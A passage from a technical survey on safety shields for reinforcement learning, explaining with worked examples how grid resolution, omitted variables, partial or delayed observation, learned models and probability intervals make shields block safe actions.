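In a two-minute run of 1,200 decisions, a miss rate of 1% would still mean about twelve unmodelled moves. Most of them would be harmless, because a missing arrow changes the shield only if it leads to an eliminated cell and no other arrow for the same action does. In Brorholt's thesis, shields computed with 16 and 256 points per cell differed in 88 of 520,000 cells. The shield computed with 256 points was stricter, as expected. Extra points can have a much larger effect. For a voltage converter on a coarse grid, going from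 two to three points per dimension made the shield reject the start state.

### The two methods on the bouncing ball

In the 2023 paper, Brorholt and colleagues ran both methods on the ball, using the same computer. A shield from JuliaReach is safe by construction, so it needed no testing. The sampled shields had to pass the million-episode test with a random agent. The researchers chose a random agent because a trained one may have learned to behave safely and so would rarely challenge the shield. If no run was unsafe, they computed a 99% confidence interval for the probability of a safe run.

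| Cell width | Method | Setting | Computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Sampling | 2 points per dimension | 1 min 50 s | Unsafe run found |
| 0.02 | Sampling | 4 points | 2 min 14 s | 99.9999% to 100% safe |
| 0.02 | Sampling | 8 points | 4 min 2 s | 99.9999% to 100% safe |
| 0.02 | Sampling | 16 points | 11 min 3 s | 99.9999% to 100% safe |
| 0.02 | JuliaReach | | not reported | No shield found |
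| 0.01 | Sampling | 2 points per dimension | 16 min 49 s | 99.9999% to 100% safe |
| 0.01 | Sampling | 4 points | 19 min 0 s | 99.9999% to 100% safe |
| 0.01 | Sampling | 8 points | 27 min 21 s | 99.9999% to 100% safe |
| 0.01 | Sampling | 16 points | 56 min 32 s | 99.9999% to 100% safe |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach | time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | Start state rejected |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach | time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | Safe by construction |

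At width 0.02, JuliaReach could not establish that any safe strategy exists. Brorholt and colleagues tentatively attribute this to its conservative estimates, and they are probably right. Sampling with 16 points per dimension, or 256 per cell, produced a shield that passed the test, so the exact model at that width most likely has a safe strategy too.

The two JuliaReach runs at width 0.01 use the same grid and system, so any difference between their shields comes from the error of the estimate. With the longer time step, a day of computing produced a shield that blocks the agent from starting. Halving the step produced a usable shield, slightly stricter than the sampled one. The two largely agreed, and by the ordering above the exact shield for that grid lies between them, so the guarantee blocked few extra actions once the time step was short enough. However, it took about 130 times as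 much computing time as sampling with four points and needed a grid with four times as many cells.

The paper's confidence intervals need a small correction. If a million independent runs are all safe, the 99% lower bound on the probability of a safe run is about 99.9995%, the figure the paper gives for its other systems. The higher figure it gives for the ball would require several million runs. At the 99.9995% bound, about one run in 200,000 could still fail, or roughly one failure in nine months of uninterrupted play.

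### What happens at the edge of the grid

A grid covers only a limited range of states. As the two shields for the bouncing ball showed, the rule for a ball that leaves the grid can determine which hits the shield allows.

Uppaal Coshy sends every simulated run that leaves the grid to one extra cell that no action leaves. By default the tool stops with an error when this happens. The user can instead declare everything outside the grid safe or unsafe, or have the tool choose by testing sample states there. Brorholt and colleagues tried the automatic choice on a grid that covers heights from 0 to 11 metres and velocities from −13 to 13 metres per second. The tool tested, among other states, a stopped ball at a height of 22 metres with a velocity of 26. Such a state may never occur, but it violates the safety property, so the tool declared everything outside the grid unsafe.

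The resulting shield is the stricter of the two. It blocks hits that could push a fast ball out of the grid. It also rules out some states entirely, because a ball at rest above about ten metres will be falling faster than 13 metres per second at some decision point, whatever the player does. A shield that counts the outside as safe allows these hits and states.

The permissive choice is reasonable for the ball, since the danger is too little speed and height. A ball fast or high enough to leave the grid still climbs to more than six metres after its worst bounce, and the player can hit it from four metres upwards. Brorholt's thesis also allowed every action outside the grid, after checking that the restricted cells were well away from the side and upper edges. But the extra cell has no arrow back into the grid, so the model contains no run that leaves and returns. A designer who treats the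 outside as safe has to show separately that a returning system will be in a safe cell, which would usually be false if the danger is too much speed or pressure.

### A guarantee or a million clean runs

Forty-one hours is not long to spend once on a shield for a machine that could kill someone. The more serious problem is that every added dimension multiplies the number of reachability queries. JuliaReach had to answer one query for each cell and action, 7.2 million in all, at about 20 milliseconds each. The queries are independent, so several computers could share them. The ball is also a favourable case, with two dimensions and linear dynamics between bounces. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) argues that reachability checks performed while the agent runs give guarantees only for a limited time ahead and become slower as they become more precise. A shield computed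 in advance covers runs of any length, but only after every cell has been analysed.

Sampling scales better and works with any system that a computer can simulate, but testing the result gives evidence only about the agent used in the test. A random agent hits the ball about half the time it can, which keeps the ball lively and far from the states where the shield has to intervene. An agent trained to hit as rarely as possible will wait until the last moment the shield permits, which is exactly when a missing arrow causes harm. In the paper on Uppaal Coshy, Brorholt and colleagues tested such an agent and found no unsafe run in 10,000, but that only puts the risk below about 0.05% per run.

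Some methods sample and then add a safety margin. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) surrounds each sampled successor with a ball. The ball's radius depends on how far the sample lies from the other points of its cell, multiplied by a Lipschitz constant, which bounds how much one step can stretch distances. The paper assumes that these constants are known. The factor of two in the moving-point example was also a Lipschitz constant, and it blocked safe actions because it was loose.

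*Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis* (2022) estimates from sampled trajectories how far states from one cell can drift apart. If each estimate fails with probability at most $\beta$, all of them hold with confidence at least $1 - n_x n_u \beta$, where $n_x$ is the number of cells and $n_u$ the number of actions. For the bouncing ball, with 3.6 million cells and two actions, an overall confidence of 99% would require $\beta$ to be about $1.4 \times 10^{-9}$. The method also estimates a Lipschitz constant from samples, and its guarantee depends on that estimate being accurate. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024) builds complete shields from data with probabilistic guarantees, and its tests include a six-dimensional spacecraft model.

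## How missing variables and merged observations block safe actions

Narrower cells help when states in the same cell differ in a variable the grid includes, such as height or speed. If two states differ only in a variable the grid leaves out, they share a cell however narrow the cells are, and the shield has to allow the same actions in both. The designer may have left the variable out to save computing time, or the shield may have no way to observe it.

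### An action must be safe for every missing value

Suppose the floor in the example of a point moving along a line is sometimes slippery, so that a move covers 0.8 instead of 0.4. Moving right is safe below 3.6 on a dry floor but only below 3.2 on a slippery one. A grid that records only the position does not distinguish the two cases, so the shield has to block moving right from 3.2 upwards and moving left below 0.8 on both floors. Counting both floors, the safe moves have a total length of 7.2 + 6.4 = 13.6. The shield allows 6.4 on each floor, or 12.8 in total, which is 94% of the safe moves. Cells of width 0.4 reach this figure, and narrower cells cannot improve it. Adding a variable for whether the floor is dry or slippery would raise it to 100%.

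In their 2024 paper, Brorholt and colleagues state the rule for any function $f$ that turns a real state into the description the grid uses. Leaving out a variable is one such function. To find where action $a$ leads from a cell $C$, the designer takes every real state that $f$ maps into $C$, applies the action to all of them, and maps the results back:

$$\text{successors}(C,a) = f\big(\delta(f^{-1}(C),a)\big).$$

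$\delta$ gives the real successors, and $f^{-1}(C)$ is the set of real states that $f$ maps to the cell $C$. The arrows between cells are then defined as on an ordinary grid.

The paper starts the elimination from the cells that lie inside $f(\varphi)$, the image of the safe set. When $f$ merges states, some of these cells may also represent unsafe states, because $f$ can map a safe state and an unsafe state to the same point. A sound shield has to start only from cells whose corresponding real states are all safe. The paper's case studies use one-to-one transformations, so this problem does not affect them.

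A shield can ignore some variables without blocking more safe actions. On the cart-pole problem, the shield ignores the cart's position and speed. Neither appears in the equations for the pole's angle and angular velocity, and the safety property concerns only the pole.

Omitting a variable can also leave the shield with no safe states. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of the water tank that must never become full or empty, and whose valve must keep its position for three steps after each change. Suppose the model records the water level and the valve position but not the time since the last change. At any level, the last change may have come only one step ago, so the sound rule blocks every change. An open valve can then fill the tank, and a closed valve can let it run empty. The elimination procedure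 therefore removes every state, although a controller with a small counter for the steps since the last change could run the tank safely forever.

### The shortcut of a default value

Uppaal Coshy, a tool by Brorholt and colleagues, lets users omit variables from the grid. Simulations still need a value for each omitted variable, so the tool uses the variable's value in the model's initial state rather than trying every possible value. The documentation warns that this can make the shield unsound and leaves users to choose sensible defaults.

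The shortcut leaves out arrows, so it can only make a shield more permissive than the sound rule would. If the water tank's initial state has a valve that last moved long ago, the shield allows the valve to change at every step, and the valve may break. Sampling more points per cell would not reveal the problem, because every point has the same default timer value. Testing the finished shield in the full model could reveal it, because the timer varies there.

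As a rule of thumb, the tool's developers say that leaving out a variable is harmless if it has the same value whenever the agent acts, or if it only tracks performance, such as cost. In the bouncing ball example, the clock that measures the time to the player's next decision meets the first condition because it is always 0 when the player decides. The count of hits meets the second because it has no effect on the ball. The valve timer meets neither condition.

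### A ball that might be rising or falling

A grid can also lose information without having fewer variables. Brorholt and colleagues redescribe the bouncing ball by its mechanical energy, which stays constant while the ball flies freely. For a ball of one kilogram at height $p$ with velocity $v$, it is

$$E = gp + \tfrac12 v^2.$$

Energy alone is not enough, because a ball with a given energy may be above or below the four metres at which the player can hit it. The grid needs a second variable. With energy and velocity, the height follows as $p = (E - \tfrac12 v^2)/g$, and a grid of only 650 cells gives a usable shield. With energy and height, the shield marks every cell unsafe, because the formula gives the speed but not its sign, so the same cell covers a ball going up and a ball coming down.

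The ball's direction matters because a hit affects rising and falling balls differently. In the model, a hit on a ball rising at speed $v$ sends it down at between $0.9v+4$ and $v+4$ metres per second. A hit on a falling ball increases its speed to 4 metres per second if it is falling more slowly than that, and otherwise has no effect. In the worst case, a bounce leaves the ball with 85% of its speed, and so about 72% of its kinetic energy.

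Take a ball four metres up that moves at 5 metres per second. Its energy is 51.7 joules.

- If the ball is rising, a hit sends it down at 8.5 metres per second or more. Its energy is then at least 75.4 joules, and after the worst bounce it still has 54.5, more than before. The player can keep this up.
- If the ball is falling, a hit does nothing. After the worst bounce it has 37.4 joules and climbs no higher than 3.8 metres, where the player cannot reach it.

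On the grid of energy and height, a rising ball and a falling ball can be the same state, and the opponent in the game can choose the falling ball every time. A hit on a falling ball adds at most 8 joules, and the player can hit it only once per fall because by the next decision it is moving too fast. Each cycle therefore takes the energy from $E$ to at most $0.72(E+8)$. A ball dropped from ten metres starts with 98 joules and has at most 77, 61, 50, 42 and 36 after successive bounces. Reaching four metres takes 39 joules, so after the fifth bounce the player can do nothing and the ball comes to rest. The same happens from any starting energy, so the elimination procedure discards every cell at every width.

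### What a shield can recover from the history

The real opponent cannot change a ball's direction at will. Because the ball starts at rest, a shield that stored previous readings could determine, from the first fall onwards, whether the ball was rising or falling. The grid shield loses the direction because it uses only the current cell.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) builds shields for partially observable Markov decision processes, in which several states may share the same observation. The shield's memory is the set of all states that fit the actions and observations so far. After each step, the shield replaces the states in the set with their possible successors and drops those that do not match the new observation. It allows an action only if, whatever the agent observes next, a safe policy still exists from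 the resulting set.

If a floor stays either dry or slippery for a whole run, the distance covered by the first move shows which it is, so a shield that uses the history can allow every truly safe move from then on. But if the floor can change at any step, the shield gains nothing from the history beyond what the current position provides.

The set of states that fit the history doesn't include their probabilities. Carr and colleagues mention an agent for which switching on a light is useful and nearly always safe, but unsafe if there is a gas leak. As long as a leak fits the history, the shield has to block the switch, whether the chance of a leak is one in two or one in a million. This is correct for a guarantee that tolerates no risk, since any state with positive probability may be the real one, but each state that can't be ruled out may make the shield block another action.

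Errors in the model cause the shield to block even more safe actions. As on a grid, a shield that only has to avoid bad states stays sound when the model includes transitions that can't actually happen. But those transitions can add an impossible state to the set of states the shield considers possible. The shield must then block any action that would be unsafe in that state until an observation happens to rule the state out.

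The memory also requires a lot of computation. A model with $n$ states has up to $2^n-1$ possible sets of states, so a designer may have to merge states again to keep the computation feasible. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) instead uses sub-shields to limit how large the sets can become.

### When observations arrive late

When observations are delayed, a shield must judge actions without access to the current state. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) computes shields that receive the state of the environment up to $\delta$ steps late. The shield has the last observed state and the $\delta$ actions the agent has taken since, but no record of what other actors did in the meantime. An action therefore counts as safe only if it is safe for everything they may have done.

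Their algorithm first solves the game without delay and then adds one step of delay at a time. If the agent cannot stay safe from a state at one delay, it cannot do so at any longer delay, so the algorithm deletes that state before continuing. This keeps the game small in practice, although the worst-case computation grows exponentially with the delay.

One experiment in the driving simulator CARLA tested a shielded car at an intersection with another car whose position it observed late. Each step lasts half a second, and the other car can accelerate or brake at 2 metres per second squared. With a delay of three steps, the other car may be 2.25 metres ahead of or behind where coasting would have taken it, and 3 metres per second faster or slower. The shield must allow for all of these cases, so it brakes earlier as the delay grows. It also switches on and off several times in one run, because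 the other driver often doesn't do the worst thing possible. The shielded car never crashed. In a second test, with pedestrians who could move one metre per step, longer delays again made the shield brake earlier.

The researchers measured the performance loss on a small grid map, where a robot collects treasures while a child chases it. The table gives averages over 100 plays of 2,000 steps each. The two shields differ only in how they replace a blocked action. The robustness shield prefers states that are many steps away from any collision, and the controllability shield prefers states that would stay safe under long delays.

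| Delay in steps | Treasures, robustness | Treasures, controllability | Interventions, robustness | Interventions, controllability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5 | 41.3 | 90.9 | 85.0 |
| 1 | 34.3 | 33.9 | 107.5 | 95.9 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 31.8 | 114.1 | 106.9 |
| 3 | 26.8 | 27.5 | 122.0 | 122.7 |

With a delay of three steps, the robot collects about a third fewer treasures than without delay. Cano Córdoba and colleagues attribute this to the larger distance the shield enforces between the robot and the child's last observed position. That is probably the main cause, but the robot also receives late information in their set-up, so some of the loss may come from its own decisions. The number of interventions is also a rough measure of how many safe actions the shield blocks, because it includes corrections of dangerous moves.

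Many of the extra moves that a delayed shield blocks would have been harmless given where the child actually was, but no sound shield with the same information could allow them. Faster sensors or better knowledge of how the child moves would let a shield allow these moves, but a finer model of the map would not.

### Merging histories in a learned model

Waga and colleagues consider an environment that has no existing model. Their shield learns one from the agent's experience during training by merging histories that appear to lead to the same situation, using a variant of the RPNI (regular positive and negative inference) algorithm.

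A small invented example shows how it works. A robot stands in a corridor with one free square between it and a wall on its right. In one episode it moves right twice and hits the wall on the second move. In another it moves left once, safely. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. It creates a state for every recorded history. Here these are the start, "left", "right" and "right, right".
2. It goes through them from the shortest history to the longest and compares each one with the states it has already accepted. Two states are compatible if merging them would never give one sequence of moves two different results.
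3. It merges a state into a compatible one if there is any. Otherwise it accepts the state as new.

The algorithm accepts the start first. No observations follow "left", so nothing contradicts merging it with the start, and the algorithm treats them as the same state. It keeps "right" separate because moving right hits the wall from there but not from the start.

The merge of "left" is wrong because the learned model treats a move left as leaving the robot where it was. After the robot moves left and then right, the model places it next to the wall, so the shield blocks another move right. The robot is actually back at the start, where that move is safe. Since the robot cannot try the move, it also cannot produce the evidence against the merge. Waga and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that the shield interferes with exploration, so the data may stay incomplete however long training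 lasts.

To limit such errors, the algorithm merges two states only if the records contain the same continuation from both and that continuation is longer than a threshold. Nothing follows "left" in the records, so it would stay a separate state. The threshold is high while episodes are short, which makes the algorithm cautious early in training, and falls as episodes get longer. The algorithm also treats untried actions as safe, because the standard construction would block every action with no recorded outcome, and the agent could then never learn what those actions do.

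When untried actions count as safe, merging histories can block additional actions but never release one. If the environment can force an accident after some action in the recorded histories, it can also do so in the merged model, which contains the same transitions. A wrong merge can still be less safe than a correct one, because a history merged into the wrong state misses the warnings recorded at the right one. The paper's safety theorem requires the learned model to reproduce the results of every possible run, and a wrong merge can break this condition.

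Waga and colleagues compared their shield with unshielded training and with an existing method called safe padding on seven tasks, with 30 training runs each. The shield had the fewest training episodes with undesired behaviour on all seven tasks and the highest reward on five. On a car-racing task, it reduced undesired episodes by about 77% compared with unshielded training and raised the average reward from 376 to 622.

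On the other two tasks, the shielded agents earned the least. In a small arena with a second robot that moves at random, the average reward was 0.07, against 0.37 without a shield. On a task where a robot must reach a goal without leaving the sidewalk, it was 0.67 against 0.93. The paper's explanation is that the shield probably also blocked useful exploration when it generalized from bad experiences. This fits with how little the shield observes in these tasks. In the arena, it observes only whether the robot has hit a wall or the other robot, so it has to infer all positions from the history. However, the experiments did not count the wrong merges, so the explanation remains a plausible guess. The final controllers in the arena were also less safe, with 73% of test episodes free of undesired behaviour, compared with 80% without a shield.

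### Leaving out possible responses

Besides merging situations, a model can leave out some of the responses possible in a situation, and this can also make the shield block safe actions. In *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024) study shields for rules that contain numbers. LTL, or linear temporal logic, is a language for statements about what must hold always or at the next step, and "modulo theories" means these statements may include comparisons such as $x < 10$.

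In the running example, the environment supplies a whole number $x$ at every step and the system answers with a whole number $y$. If $x$ is below 10, the next output must be above 9. If $x$ is at least 10, the current output must not exceed $x$. The system can always satisfy both rules by answering 10.

To compute a shield, the method first replaces the comparisons with yes/no variables, a step called Boolean abstraction. It then lists, for each kind of input, which combinations of answers to "is $y$ above 9?" and "is $y$ at most $x$?" the system can produce. If $x$ is 9, two combinations are possible. An output $y$ of 10 or more gives "yes, no", and an output of 9 or less gives "no, yes". If $x$ is 8 or less, a third combination is possible, because an output above $x$ but not above 9 gives "no, no".

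Inputs of 8 or less leave the system more options than an input of 9, so they don't help an opponent who wants to make the system fail. The abstraction can therefore omit them when the only question is whether the system can always satisfy the rules, which also saves computing time. But a shield built this way treats every input below 10 as if it were 9, and its model lacks the combination "no, no".

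Suppose the input is 0 and the previous input was at least 10, so the rules allow any current output. If the system proposes 2, the shield still overrides it, for example with −1. It would also override every other output from 1 to 9, but it allows 0 and 10. A shield that kept the omitted group of inputs would allow all of these outputs.

Rodríguez and colleagues describe a second way a shield can come to override safe outputs. A designer can build the shield from a single controller, which picks one combination of answers at each step, instead of from the set of all winning moves. The shield then overrides any output that doesn't match the controller's pick, even if that output is just as safe. Computing one controller is faster, and computing all winning moves doesn't always finish.

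The paper suggests that an intrusive shield may be preferable in especially critical tasks, where the specification should take priority over the learned policy. The paper's own theorems make this hard to justify, because they guarantee the same specification for both kinds of shield. The stricter shield adds protection only if the specification is incomplete, and then only by luck, because the outputs it blocks depend on which combinations the designer left out.

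## How intervals on transition probabilities block safe actions

The shields described so far ignore probabilities. In some systems every action might lead to danger, so even a shield built from an exact model blocks them all. Probabilistic shields avoid this by allowing actions with a small risk, but building them requires the probability of each outcome. If the designer knows only that a probability lies between two bounds, a cautious shield has to use the worse bound, and it then blocks actions whose real risk is acceptable.

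### A cap on the risk

A probabilistic shield looks a fixed number of steps $h$ ahead, called the horizon. The risk of an action is the probability of reaching an unsafe state within the horizon if the agent takes that action now and then acts as safely as possible. The risk of an unsafe state is 1, and with no steps left the risk of a safe state is 0. For every other case, the risk follows from the risks one step shorter:

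$$R_h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, R_{h-1}(s'), \qquad R_h(s) = \min_{a} R_h(s,a).$$

The shield allows an action if its risk does not exceed a cap. In an example from *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, the horizon is 15 steps and the cap is 5%.

The minimum in the second equation assumes perfect caution after the current action, but nothing forces the agent to be cautious. At the next step, the shield applies the same cap again without counting the risk the agent has already taken. A cap of 5% therefore limits the risk of each decision, not of the whole run. A stricter shield could assume the worst later decisions instead, but *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) warns that this could leave some states without any allowed action and restrict the agent too much.

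Even if later decisions are cautious, a fixed cap on risk can block every action in a state. For example, if the safest action has a risk of 8%, a cap of 5% blocks them all. In such states, *Easy-to-Use Shielding* uses a fallback that allows only the least risky actions.

Jansen and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing each action with the safest one in the same state. Their shield allows an action $a$ if

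$$\delta \cdot R_h(s,a) \le \min_{a'} R_h(s,a'),$$

where $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\delta = 0.5$, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. With $\delta = 1$ only the safest actions remain, and with $\delta = 0$ the shield blocks nothing. The safest action always passes its own test, so no state is ever left without actions.

The relative rule sets no fixed limit on risk. With $\delta = 0.5$, the shield allows risks of up to 60% in a state where the safest action has a risk of 30%. The rule can also be much stricter than a fixed limit. If one action in a state has no risk, the right-hand side is zero, and the shield blocks every action with any risk for any positive $\delta$.

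### The worst probabilities the bounds permit

An interval MDP is a Markov decision process in which each transition has a lower and an upper bound instead of a single probability. To compute the risk of an action, a cautious shield imagines an adversary who picks the probabilities:

$$\overline{R}_h(s,a) = \max_{p} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, \overline{R}_{h-1}(s').$$

The maximum is over all $p$ that satisfy the bounds and sum to 1. As before, $\overline{R}_h(s)$ is the smallest of these values over all actions.

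The adversary cannot simply use every upper bound, because the sum would usually exceed 1. Take an action with three possible outcomes: a crash with a probability between 10% and 30%, a state with a remaining risk of 20% with a probability between 20% and 50%, and a harmless state with a probability between 40% and 60%. The worst case follows in three steps:

1. Give each outcome its lower bound. This uses up 10% + 20% + 40% = 70%.
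2. Give as much of the remaining 30% as possible to the worst outcome. The crash rises to its upper bound of 30%, which leaves 10%.
3. Give the rest to the next worst outcome, which rises to 30%.

The worst-case risk is 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 36%. If the adversary favoured the harmless state instead, the risk would be 16%. The bounds alone do not determine where the true risk lies between these values.

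*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of a blocked action. An action leads to an unsafe state with a probability between 10% and 30%, and the application tolerates 20%. The cautious shield, which the paper calls robust, uses the upper bound and blocks the action. This is correct if the true probability is 28%, but if it is 12%, the agent loses a safe action. An optimistic shield uses the lower bound and allows the action in both cases, so it cannot guarantee safety.

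Under a fixed risk cap, widening the intervals can block more actions but cannot unblock any. The adversary keeps all its earlier choices and gains new ones, so no action's worst-case risk can fall. Adding arrows to a grid has the same effect.

The fallback can also go wrong because it compares worst cases. Suppose the cap is 3% and the agent has two actions. The first has a true risk of 5%, and plenty of data puts it between 4% and 6%. The second has a true risk of 1%, but there is so little data that the designer can only place it between 0% and 14%. Both worst cases exceed the cap, so the shield falls back on the first action, whose worst case is smaller, and blocks the second, even though only the second satisfies the cap. Brorholt and colleagues give a similar explanation for why a robust shield kept a simulated aircraft on a familiar but imperfect route.

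### Small uncertainties add up over the horizon

An interval that looks narrow for one step can become wide over several. Suppose every step of a task carries a 2% risk of an accident, whichever action the agent takes, and the designer knows only that this risk lies between 1% and 5%. Over $n$ steps the total risk is $1-(1-q)^n$, where $q$ is the risk per step.

| Steps | Risk at the lower bound (1%) | True risk (2%) | Risk at the upper bound (5%) |
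|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 10% | 23% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 40% |
| 20 | 18% | 33% | 64% |

With a 20% cap on risk, a shield using the true risk would let the agent take on a task of up to 11 steps, while the cautious shield allows at most 4. A ten-step task has a true risk within the cap, but its worst-case risk is twice the cap.

A shorter horizon reduces this effect, but the shield then misses dangers further ahead. Jansen and colleagues used ten steps in their experiments, partly because errors in a learned model accumulate and partly because the risk over an unlimited time is often 100%. In their version of Pac-Man, a ten-step shield raised the share of games won from 4% to 84% on a small map with one ghost. On larger maps with three or four ghosts, the shares won with the shield were 7% and 0%, because it could not keep the ghosts from encircling the player for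 long enough to win.

The interval model also lets the adversary choose separately for every state and action, which can add risks that never occur together. For example, a drone might pass a wall on its north side and then one on its south side, in a steady wind of unknown direction. A south wind gives it a 10% risk of hitting the north wall and no risk at the south wall, and a north wind does the reverse. Either way, the total risk is 10%. In the interval model, the risk at each wall lies between 0% and 10%, so the adversary can choose a south wind at the first wall and a north wind at the second, which raises the worst case to 19%. A shield with a 15% cap therefore blocks a safe route. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues make the same independence assumption in their robust MDPs, which generalize interval MDPs to other sets of probabilities. They point out that without such an assumption,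 finding the best robust policy is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

### Width that more data removes

Designers often get their intervals from samples. They try an action $N$ times in a state, count how often each outcome occurs, and put a margin around the observed frequency. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an observed average strays from the true one, gives the margin

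$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where $\delta$ is now the probability that the interval misses the true value. At 99% confidence, 100 samples give a margin of 0.163 and 10,000 samples give 0.016. Halving the margin takes four times as many samples.

These figures are for a single transition, but the intervals for all transitions must hold at once. In a model with 1,000 transitions, 99% confidence overall requires 99.999% for each, and the margins grow to 0.247 and 0.025. Making $\delta$ a thousand times smaller widens the intervals by only about half, because the margin depends on $\delta$ only through a logarithm.

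For rare accidents, the choice of statistical method matters more than the number of transitions. Hoeffding's margin is the same whether the observed frequency is 0% or 50%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is much narrower near 0% and 100%. If 100 samples contain no accident, its upper bound at 99% confidence is 5.2%, compared with 16.3% under Hoeffding's inequality. After 10,000 samples without an accident, the bounds are 0.05% and 1.6%, so a shield that caps the accident probability at 1% would still block the action if it used Hoeffding's inequality.

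Neither method can prove from accident-free samples alone that an accident is impossible. Many interval shields therefore assume that the designer already knows which transitions exist, and set the probability of all others to zero. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also study the case where the designer doesn't know this, assuming instead that every existing transition has at least some minimum probability. If the lower bounds of the observed outcomes add up to more than 1 minus this minimum, any unobserved transition would have a probability below the minimum, so it can be ruled out. For example, if the minimum is 5% and every sample had the same outcome, it takes 104 samples to rule out any other outcome at 99% confidence.

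### Width that only refinement removes

Merging states creates uncertainty that no amount of data removes. If an action has an accident risk of 1% in one state and 5% in another, and the model merges the two, the interval has to run from 1% to 5%, even if the designer knows both numbers exactly.

The moving point from the earlier example shows how the width of a probability interval depends on the cells. Suppose that a random disturbance shifts each move by up to 0.2 in either direction, with all values equally likely. A move to the right from a position $x$ between 3.4 and 3.8 then leaves the interval $[0,4)$ with probability $(x-3.4)/0.4$. A longer horizon does not increase this probability, because the point can always step back from the wall without risk. With a cap of 5%, moving right is acceptable up to $x = 3.42$. The table shows what happens to the cell that contains this position.

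| Cell width | Cell | True risk within the cell | Acceptable length the shield blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $[3, 3.5)$ | 0% to 25% | 0.42 |
| 0.25 | $[3.25, 3.5)$ | 0% to 25% | 0.17 |
| 0.125 | $[3.375, 3.5)$ | 0% to 25% | 0.045 |
| 0.0625 | $[3.375, 3.4375)$ | 0% to 9.4% | 0.045 |
| 0.03125 | $[3.40625, 3.4375)$ | 1.6% to 9.4% | 0.014 |

At first, refinement doesn't narrow the interval at all, though it does shrink the cell to which the interval applies.

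Counting accidents in the whole cell, as a designer who doesn't know the formula might do, is unsound. If the sampled positions are spread evenly over $[3, 3.5)$, about 2.5% of the moves to the right leave the interval. With 10,000 samples, Hoeffding's inequality gives a range from 0.9% to 4.1%, which is below the 5% cap, so the shield allows the move everywhere in the cell. But from positions close to 3.5, the true risk is almost 25%.

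The statistics correctly estimate the average risk over the sampled positions, but a learning agent will distribute its visits differently. If its reward lies near the wall, it will repeatedly return to the dangerous end of the cell. Drawing more samples in the same way would narrow the interval without correcting this mismatch.

Jansen and colleagues pool data in this way for the ghosts in Pac-Man. They divide the map into zones relative to the ghost, such as near or far and north or south, and assume the ghost behaves the same wherever the player is within a zone. This speeds up learning and lets them reuse the results on other maps. If a ghost chases a player two squares away but ignores one five squares away, and both distances count as near, the pooled estimate understates the danger at two squares.

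*Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* treats the two kinds of error separately. It uses the samples to learn a function that predicts the next state from any point, and to bound the prediction error. It then applies this function to the whole cell and allows for the prediction error, the random noise and the spread of the points within the cell. The intervals are sound for every point, but only if the unknown dynamics are smooth in a specific sense and the designer can bound how strongly they vary. The noise must also be bounded, because unbounded noise would eventually push any system out of a bounded region, making the risk over unlimited time 100%.

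Finer cells reduce the error from merging but leave fewer samples per cell. Suppose a designer has recorded 10,000 moves to the right, spread evenly over $[0,4)$, and doesn't know how far a move can go. With cells of width 0.5, each cell has 1,250 samples and the Hoeffding margin is 4.6%, so a middle cell with no recorded accidents passes the 5% cap for a single step. With cells of width 0.25, each cell has 625 samples and the margin is 6.5%, so the shield blocks moving right everywhere. If the data on moves to the left are similar, the shield is empty. The Clopper–Pearson bound for 625 samples without accidents is 0.8%, so a better statistical method would solve the problem here without more data.

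### Interval shields for a fixed data set

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from existing records, so it cannot narrow its intervals by collecting more data. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) compute a shield from such records in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the designer knows which states are unsafe, which states the agent should reach, and which transitions exist. They set a Hoeffding margin for each transition and compute the worst-case probability of reaching a target state without entering an unsafe one. The shield allows an action if the resulting probability of failure stays below the cap. With a chosen confidence, 90% in the experiments, every allowed action also satisfies the cap in the real environment.

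This theorem assumes that every state has at least one action that passes. If the intervals are so wide that no action passes in some states, the shield falls back on the actions whose worst-case probabilities are close to the best available, and the guarantee no longer covers those states. Galesloot and colleagues also acknowledge that the shield may block more actions than a shield based on the true probabilities would.

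The experiments covered four tasks with 1,000 runs each. The learning methods start from an existing policy and change it where the data justify doing so. The shielded versions also remove the blocked actions from that policy. On Frozen Lake, a grid of 64 squares with holes in the ice, the shielded methods trained on small data sets avoided the holes but did not reach the goal. With more data, they matched the unshielded methods.

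The unshielded methods could take the actions that the shield blocked, but they generally had lower returns when data were scarce. Like the shielded methods, they failed to reach the goal on Frozen Lake with small data sets, but they also fell into holes. On a Pac-Man task with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs had a better average than all unshielded runs at every data size. Blocking safe actions did little harm here because the agent did not have enough data to use them well. The experiments did not measure how many safe actions the shield blocked, so they don't show how much of the remaining loss came from wide intervals.

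Samples can also be used to model the sensors rather than the environment. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) estimates intervals for how often a perception system misreads the state, and builds a shield that is safe for all error rates within those intervals.

### A budget for the whole run

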